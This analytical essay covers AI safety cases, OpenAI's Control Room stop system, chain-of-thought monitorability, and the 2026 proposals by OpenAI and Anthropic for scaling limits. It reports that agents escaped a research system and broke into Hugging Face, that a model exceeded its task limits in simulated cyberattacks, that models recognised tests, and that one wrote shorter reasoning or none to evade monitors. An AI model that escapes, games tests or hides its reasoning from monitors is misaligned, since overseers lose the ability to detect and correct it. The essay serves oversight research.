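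Individual vetoes catch more mistakes than a majority vote. If three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judge independently, at least one will spot it seven times in eight, while a majority will spot it half the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company. The blogger thezvi would also have given vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power was not confined to one level of management.

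The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in the leader's performance reviews. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

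After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by altering parts of the training and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Employees can ask to see the original records. OpenAI must tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. This duty covers only incidents, so OpenAI could keep its argument for starting a run secret if the run had none.

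thezvi called the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but did not think that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the habit of listing risks, and he wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if its safeguards stopped it. His second point is easy to accept, since a failed attempt is evidence against the first claim in the example even when it supports the second.

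### What OpenAI was doing by November

In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. It described a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make one for AI as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power. It was also working on a framework to codify the practices.

The first clear sign of a working safety-case requirement came on 9 November, when OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the software cuts off output within 35 seconds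 of the instruction. OpenAI wants to reduce that delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this default already applied to frontier research and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company continuously searches for models running outside the system. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no count of the jobs it has stopped or the false alarms it has acted on.

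OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews go beyond the September guidelines, which did not cover deployment. It is not publicly known whether a dissenting report or a veto has ever changed a training run.

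### The company judges its own case

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not pretraining. That is a sensible place to start because the developer already has a model to test, but by that stage someone could also steal the model's weights.

OpenAI writes, challenges and approves the case itself, and no one outside the company has to agree before a run begins. According to the November post, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, and the board's committee may oversee them.

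On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to place assessors inside the company. Transluce will see safety-case documents during a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. When a company sets its own rules, the most important check is whether it follows them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

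In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

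The dissenting report depends on employees being willing to write a damaging one. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about how easily people could follow the reasoning of new models. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over their contact with outside safety organisations. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, employees may well be more careful about what they put in a dissenting report.

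A breach of the guidelines carries no outside penalty. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under state law. But the risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with that law and the EU's AI Act, apply to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so a run that started without a safety case would probably not violate it. The company could still face legal trouble if the run did harm, but a lawsuit after an incident does not replace a check before the run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, with the state's attorney general citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

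### Predicting a model that does not exist

During reinforcement learning, the developer can pause at any point, test the model and write a safety case for the next stretch of training. To write it, the developer still has to predict what the model will learn during that stretch.

OpenAI's research on chains of thought shows how quickly such a prediction can fail. Monitors read a model's reasoning for signs that it plans to break a rule, which works only if the model cannot easily disguise what it writes. OpenAI and several universities tested whether models could alter their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this only 0.3 per cent of the time in long chains of reasoning. An earlier model told to avoid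 the word "XOR" used it, noticed the mistake, then used it four more times. The study, whose results OpenAI considered encouraging, also found that one common kind of reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning.

A safety case written that spring could reasonably have cited this study as evidence that monitoring would keep working. By September the trend had reversed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, with reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. These three scores come from the same test, but the earlier score of 0.3 per cent is not directly comparable with them because longer chains are harder to control.

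### When the model recognises the test

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still learn little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see violations in 2 of every 100 tests. If the next version misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 19 out of 20 tests, testers will see violations in 0.5 of every 100 and may wrongly report a fourfold improvement.

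OpenAI's reports suggest that this problem is growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. thezvi concluded that OpenAI was losing ground, since he expected such tests to become more misleading as models improved. The scores do not prove this, but they are weaker evidence of safety than the same scores from a model that could not recognise the tests.

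Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks inside OpenAI, Astra set off roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. But in AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra carried out a full attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. Its attack rate fell substantially when AISI stated explicitly that anything not on a list was off limits. The author of a safety case would have to decide which of these tests most resembled the planned training run, and an author who wanted the run to go ahead could easily choose the wrong one.

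### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

If tests before a run are unreliable, the safety case relies more on catching bad behaviour during the run. That depends on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's chain of thought, Astra sometimes wrote a much shorter one. In some successful simulated attacks, it used its tools without writing any reasoning.

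OpenAI cautioned that these findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade the monitors. The company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and evasion seemed mostly limited to tasks that needed little reasoning. These are substantial reasons not to treat Astra as a model that routinely deceives its overseers. But GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitors in some tests.

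A later OpenAI study of the causes, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that newer models could solve more problems without writing down the intermediate steps, and that architecture, training methods and attempts to save computing power all contributed. It also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, so the 60.9 per cent figure is only an indirect sign of risk.

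Developers can partly choose how monitorable a model is. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. A developer that uses the extra computing power for safety puts itself at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that several experts feared Astra's design, which lets the model do more of its thinking before it writes each piece of text, would encourage other companies to go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

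### How safe is safe enough

"Acceptably unlikely" in the example must be defined by a number or some other standard, and AI developers have not agreed on one. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. Wasil and his co-authors wanted regulators to set risk limits for AI too. Under OpenAI's guidelines, senior leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and two of them could reasonably disagree about the same case.

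Even with a limit, proving that a risk is very small takes a lot of evidence. If a team makes 300 independent attempts to break out of a research system and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. The result would apply only to attackers as capable as those in the test, while the model keeps improving during training.

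Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has asked for international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Shared definitions would make safety cases easier to compare, but a company could meet a standard of evidence and still accept more risk than the public would.

### The argument for small, staged cases

These difficulties are most serious for a single case that a new model will be safe in every respect. A case for two weeks of training in a closed system has to show much less, and if it is wrong, the developer may find out in time to stop. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should adopt rough safety practices early and keep improving them, since waiting for mature ones could easily take decades. He suggested that critics should focus less on the rigour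 of a first version than on how often the company revises it and whether the company answers the questions it left open.

Apollo's assessment will examine four limited claims about whether OpenAI's models work covertly against the company: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people will spend four months on the assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are just unfavourable.

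Developers can also test their claims about monitoring. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then taken another 30 minutes to decide and Control Room had taken 35 seconds to act, more than 29 hours would still have remained before the break-in. The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. A faster model would also leave less time to respond.

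The September escape was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. The second claim in the example would have failed, but the third held because monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A layered safety case can still hold when one layer fails, but in September that depended on monitoring, which will become less reliable if models' reasoning becomes harder to follow.

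## Shared limits proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

A safety case can stop one company's training run without stopping its rivals' runs. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed rules that would bind all the leading developers. OpenAI wants the developers to agree on common standards, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law.

OpenAI's proposal began with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale at full speed "for much longer", as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other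 measurements, and that none cross it until researchers had become better at understanding and monitoring models.

### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity measures how much probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually appeared. Averaging the natural logarithms of those tokens' probabilities and reversing the sign gives the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Raschka's *perplexity what it means* describes perplexity as the exponential of this value.

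Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. These multiply to 0.04, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.04) ÷ 4, or about 0.80, and the perplexity is about 2.24. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.45, for a log-perplexity of about 0.68 and a perplexity of about 1.98.

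Developers run this test on text they have kept out of training. OpenAI's main test set is its internal computer code, and Pachocki published the company's scores on it. The middle column below shows each score as the typical probability of the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with the score |
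|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | An unnamed model: groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which nobody has identified yet |

The whole range from the first ChatGPT to models that do not yet exist covers about 14 percentage points, so a limit would have to be accurate to about the second decimal place.

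### Why Pachocki chose it

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out. Benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models and still finds it informative.

His more urgent reason is that AI could suddenly speed up AI research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade to the model at 0.76, they began solving one after another. He thinks a similar jump could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to match it. A perplexity limit would apply however much of the research AI had done, so developers and regulators would not have to settle how much of a company's acceleration AI had caused, a question that divided readers of Anthropic's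 data in the autumn.

Perplexity also has an advantage over raw compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Effective compute needs a measure of performance, and Pachocki has in effect chosen perplexity. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

A developer can also follow a model's prediction error throughout pretraining, see a limit approaching and stop before reaching it, whereas most tests for dangerous abilities need a more finished model.

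Pachocki asked for developers to have shared norms for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and for attacking the safety cases written for them, by the time anyone first uses such models. He also asked for a first limit on scaling and a concrete achievement that would allow developers to go past it, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. Developers could scale as they liked below the first limit. At the limit they would face a safety-before-scaling rule, because they could not go further without progress on monitoring.

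### Comparing scores between companies

Two equally good models can have very different log-perplexity scores if their companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose both models give a certain word a probability of 1 in 8. One treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity on that word is ln 8, or 2.08. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 2, so its average is ln 2, or 0.69, per token. Lambert also notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the size of a model's vocabulary is enough to lower its perplexity.

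Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte to fix this. Both models in the example need three bits to identify the word, so if the word is six bytes long, both score 0.5 bits per byte. Suleyman also reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is sound because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set, but Suleyman called this access a special case.

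A common test set would give a company approaching a limit a reason to seek a bad score. It could use longer tokens, or leave out of its training data the kind of text it expected to be tested on. An independent body would have to keep the test text secret and change it regularly.

OpenAI's published history may also contain errors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi relays a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokens after GPT-4. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

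### Progress that perplexity does not register

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. thezvi observed that in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity score. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its reasoning models.

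That is a serious weakness in a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also proposed "other measurements". The score has become more useful since then because, according to thezvi, pretraining improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again in OpenAI's next internal model.

Nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Yudkowsky, who wants advanced AI development shut down, pointed out that nobody had predicted the scores at which abilities would appear, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about danger, much as a limit of 10²⁶ operations is. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also warn that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

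Some text is impossible to predict perfectly, so the score has an unknown floor. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in ability. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability from one limit to the next.

The disclosure was still valuable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Anthropic had not, and thezvi thought securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December because it had just sold shares to the public. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named one as an alternative.

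### OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November OpenAI adopted the idea as a company position, with two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second is that progress past each successive capability threshold should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

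The second principle would require developers to show safety evidence before scaling. OpenAI, which has had a responsible scaling policy since 2023, now wants this rule to apply to the whole industry. Perplexity and other tests would define the thresholds. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that their models can be monitored well, since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

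Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI gave a number for the first limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki had not said what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The later statement identified monitorability as the subject of the first test but did not specify a passing score, a verifier or a penalty. OpenAI accepted that interpreting the standards would require some judgement.

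It is also unclear whether each developer must reach the milestone or the field must reach it together. If each company had to qualify separately, one with easily monitored models could go ahead while others waited. That would reward developers for spending extra computing power on readable reasoning, which currently puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If one company's breakthrough lifted the limits for everyone, a company could leave the work to its rivals.

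OpenAI's main argument for shared standards is that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable rules. It gave its September pause as an example. But if no one verified compliance with an agreement, OpenAI would know little more about its rivals' conduct than it does now.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his proposal a few hours before OpenAI's statement. It develops a position he took in June. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that he no longer thought transparency laws were enough and wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. Anthropic's June framework covered developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November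 principles also exclude smaller companies.

The first principle, risk assessment, would require a company to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and again at release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company would also have to report serious incidents. California and New York already require incident reports, and California also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The assessment before training would be new, since neither state requires one. It would not stop a company from training or using a model unless someone could reject the assessment.

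Amodei wants independent auditors for these reports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports this but does not know how a law could define the reports so that an unwilling company would find them hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one document to comply with California's law and another to govern its own decisions.

Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test and audit models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could use a clearly defined procedure to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society. They would presumably have to find such a risk before acting, so a developer might well be able to continue after inconclusive tests, as it can under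 a simple RSP.

The third principle would require every frontier company to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, modeled on bank supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to this voluntarily. thezvi thought neither had fully provided this access, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. A law could specify how much they may withhold.

The fourth is a mandatory waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

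Finally, Amodei wants regulators to control the pace of frontier AI development. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. If a model reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, the authorities could block its training or deployment. He proposed no values for the thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them, such as CAISSI, an American agency that already works with Anthropic on testing.

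This last power is stronger than the blocking power in the second principle, because the agency would only have to show that the developer had fallen short of a standard, not that a model was dangerous. The wording of the law would determine whether a developer with no evidence either way had fallen short. The agency would also need a forecast, or tests during training, to apply a capability threshold to an unfinished model.

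| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards agreed among developers | Federal law |
| Trigger | Perplexity and other tests | Capability thresholds; the start of training, internal use or release |
| First threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evidence needed to proceed | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Safety and security that match the model's capability |
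| Who checks | Not stated | An agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Consequence of falling short | Not stated | The authorities can block training, internal use or release |

OpenAI's proposal is clearer about who carries the burden of proof and Amodei's about who could stop a company, but the two are compatible. Amodei called OpenAI's metric a step towards a common measure of capability, and an agency could use it as one of its thresholds.

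### How much a waiting period would slow things down

The wait is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. He called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The law would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, people could study the new model and the company could use it for safety work.

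The effect of the wait depends on how fast each model can build the next. If each generation waits W days and then takes T days to produce the next, a company can complete at most 365 ÷ (W + T) generations a year.

| Time a model needs to build its successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
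| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait slows development fairly little when each new model takes a long time to build. If models could build their successors in ten days, the wait would cut the number of generations by nine-tenths. It would limit each company to about four generations a year, however fast its models worked.

The calculation makes the rule look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that only the newest model does the research. A company's staff and its previous model could keep working during the wait. A company could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". Ten successive gains of 10 per cent compound to a factor of 2.6. The exemption for safety research also needs a boundary, because work that makes a model follow instructions better can make it a better researcher.

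More fundamentally, the wait ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, even if no one has shown that the model is safe. The rule allows time to collect safety evidence but does not require any, so it is a safety-before-scaling rule only if a law combines it with the fifth principle.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. It can use the model for security and alignment work once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Two weeks is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, and he admits the difference is large. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops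 a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

That is true, and a company has an obvious reason to impose less on itself than on everybody. But two weeks leaves outsiders very little time to study a model. Amodei describes this trial and Anthropic's other measures, including the delayed pretraining run, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic also told investors in its share sale prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

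### The draft bill of October

Amodei's essay differs sharply from a draft federal bill by Anthropic that became public in October. The draft would have overridden state laws, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Diario TI. It would also have let a court act only on foreseeable and imminent danger.

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants existing liability to continue, so that following the AI law would not protect a company from a lawsuit if it had failed to take reasonable care.

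The requirement of imminent danger would have mattered most during training. If an agency learned that a company was three months into a pretraining run and had no reliable way to monitor the finished model, Amodei's fifth principle would allow the agency to halt the run. The October draft would have required the agency to persuade a court that harm was imminent, even though the model was incomplete and nobody was using it. The first version of California's SB 1047 restricted injunctions in a similar way, but legislators later removed the restriction.

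Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes in essays. The contrast between the essay and the draft bill gives this criticism some force. Legislators are more likely to work from a draft bill than from a list of principles, and the essay offers no statutory wording to replace the draft's.

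The draft can be defended as a compromise. A company that wants a bill to pass may propose a weaker one than it would like, and a court test protects developers from an official who acts on a hunch or a grudge. Amodei had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. thezvi, who wants states to stay free to regulate frontier AI, acknowledged that the newer proposals to override state laws at least offered something in return. These points don't explain why the draft required imminent danger, since a court could review an agency's evidence under a less demanding test.

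### Who could enforce a shared limit

The existing agreement among the leading companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Mint describes the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", as self-regulation with four layers of oversight. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

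Altman presented perplexity as a way to carry out the accord, because the signatories had agreed to establish standards and best practices. The accord is a reasonable place to start the discussion, since most of the leading American developers have already signed it. Microsoft has not signed, though it has published a score comparable with OpenAI's. A company that crossed an agreed limit would not be breaking any law.

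The companies will continue to judge themselves until a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI exists. The authority might take on the necessary technical work of choosing the test text and keeping it secret, converting scores between companies, defining the monitoring milestone, and deciding when a developer has reached it. If it did all this, it would supply much of what OpenAI left out. It would still need access to models during training, and either the power to halt a run or a regulator willing to act on its findings.

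### Those who want a ban or a longer pause

Some critics would find these proposals too weak even if they were enforced. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath* quotes Casar's shorter demand, "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI and Amodei both assume that developers should eventually proceed, and they propose conditions for doing so. A ban has the advantage of not requiring agreement on what evidence would be enough, since nobody can yet say what would be.

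A ban needs a definition of what it forbids. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, as Freedom Bunker notes, while people still direct the work. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, and a ban on superintelligence would need a test that works before a developer has built such a system. Perplexity limits and waiting periods would be easier to check, but they are less closely related to what Casar and Sanders fear.

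In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of pause, which might last ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. The plan relies on the few companies that control much of the chip supply chain, so enforcement would not depend on developers reporting their scores honestly. Training chips already in data centres would still work, so governments would have to control those separately. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

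thezvi's objection is to the premise of Amodei's essay, which is that careful companies can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead is an argument against a pause by one side, and does not apply to a pause by all of them.

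Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that a company that voluntarily holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. This is a reason not to rely on the 14-day trial and to want an enforceable version of OpenAI's standards. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, since one company that did not comply could endanger the public.

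### Regulatory capture and the lead over China

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut competitors out of the market.

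The first complaint is a good one, because an agency that can block training could favour one company or use safety as a pretext for political demands. The procedures Amodei wants and appeals to a court would reduce that danger but not eliminate it. The second complaint is less convincing about who the rules would burden, because small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier. A fixed limit would also help companies that are behind. If the limit were 0.70, a developer at 0.82 could keep improving while the leader waited. But incumbents might still shape the tests and standards that a newcomer would eventually have to meet.

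Another concern is that Chinese developers could catch up while a limit bound only American companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait applied to two successive generations could shorten that lead by up to 180 days, which is about the lower end of his estimate, though the actual loss would be smaller because other research would continue. A limit that stayed in force until somebody invented a better monitor could easily outlast the lead.

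Amodei proposes slowing China with export controls on chips and restrictions on remote access to data centres while the United States seeks an agreement on safety. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and leaves room for reasonable precautions. Both arguments support a wait of a few months more strongly than an indefinite limit, which would probably need China's participation.

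## The same training run under each rule

The rules described so far measure different things at different times, so they are easier to compare when each is applied to the same invented training run.

Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ operations to train its best model and plans to use 16 times as many, or 1.6 × 10²⁶, to pretrain the next one. Pretraining runs at a steady rate for 80 days with unchanged algorithms, and reinforcement learning follows. On day 60, at 12 times the old model's compute, the new model becomes able to guide people with basic scientific training through making a known type of biological weapon. Nobody knows in advance that this will happen. The developer last ran tests and published a risk report just before the run began. Its security would stop opportunistic thieves but not criminal groups.

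### Anthropic's policies of 2023 and 2026

Under the 2023 policy, the developer could start without any evidence about the finished model. The first test would come on day 20, when the run reached 4 times the old compute. If the safety buffer worked, the test would find warning signs, and the developer would have to pause because it lacked ASL-3 security. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. But the developer would run and interpret the tests itself, and if it kept training anyway, it would mainly risk its reputation.

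The test on day 20 is more likely to find something if the ability emerges gradually. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change within a threefold increase or less, too fast for Anthropic's fourfold interval. If the first signs in the invented run appeared just after 4 times the old compute, the test on day 20 would miss them and the next would come on day 80. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which called for a test at every doubling, would add one on day 40, when the signs might be visible and the danger would still be 20 days away.

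Anthropic's 2026 policy has no compute trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and the appendix on competitors. Under the terms Anthropic set between February and May, the developer would not have to show anything before the run. Its next Risk Report would be due around day 90 at the earliest, after the run had ended. If managers noticed the new ability on day 60 and decided that it posed significant additional risk, they would have 30 days to publish a discussion, so it might not appear until day 90 either.

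No test result would oblige the developer to stop this run. Without ASL-3 protections, the company would be breaking its commitment, but the policy does not require a halt in that case. The delays in the appendix on competitors apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a developer with a long lead would be as free to continue as one in a close race. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to continue. Anthropic itself is in a better position than the invented company because, as Williams and Freund point out, the rewrite did not lower any protection Anthropic already had.

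### The Future of Life Institute's standards and SB 1047

The planned run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so the Future of Life Institute's 2023 standards would put it at ASL-3. A national authority would have to approve a safety plan before day 1. The policy sets no standard for the plan, so whether the weak security led to a refusal would depend on how strict the official was. The developer would next need the authorities' consent to deploy the model, some time after day 80. If it trained without approval, it could expect them to refuse deployment, and it would be liable for harm if someone stole the weights. The policy lists no fine for the unapproved training itself.

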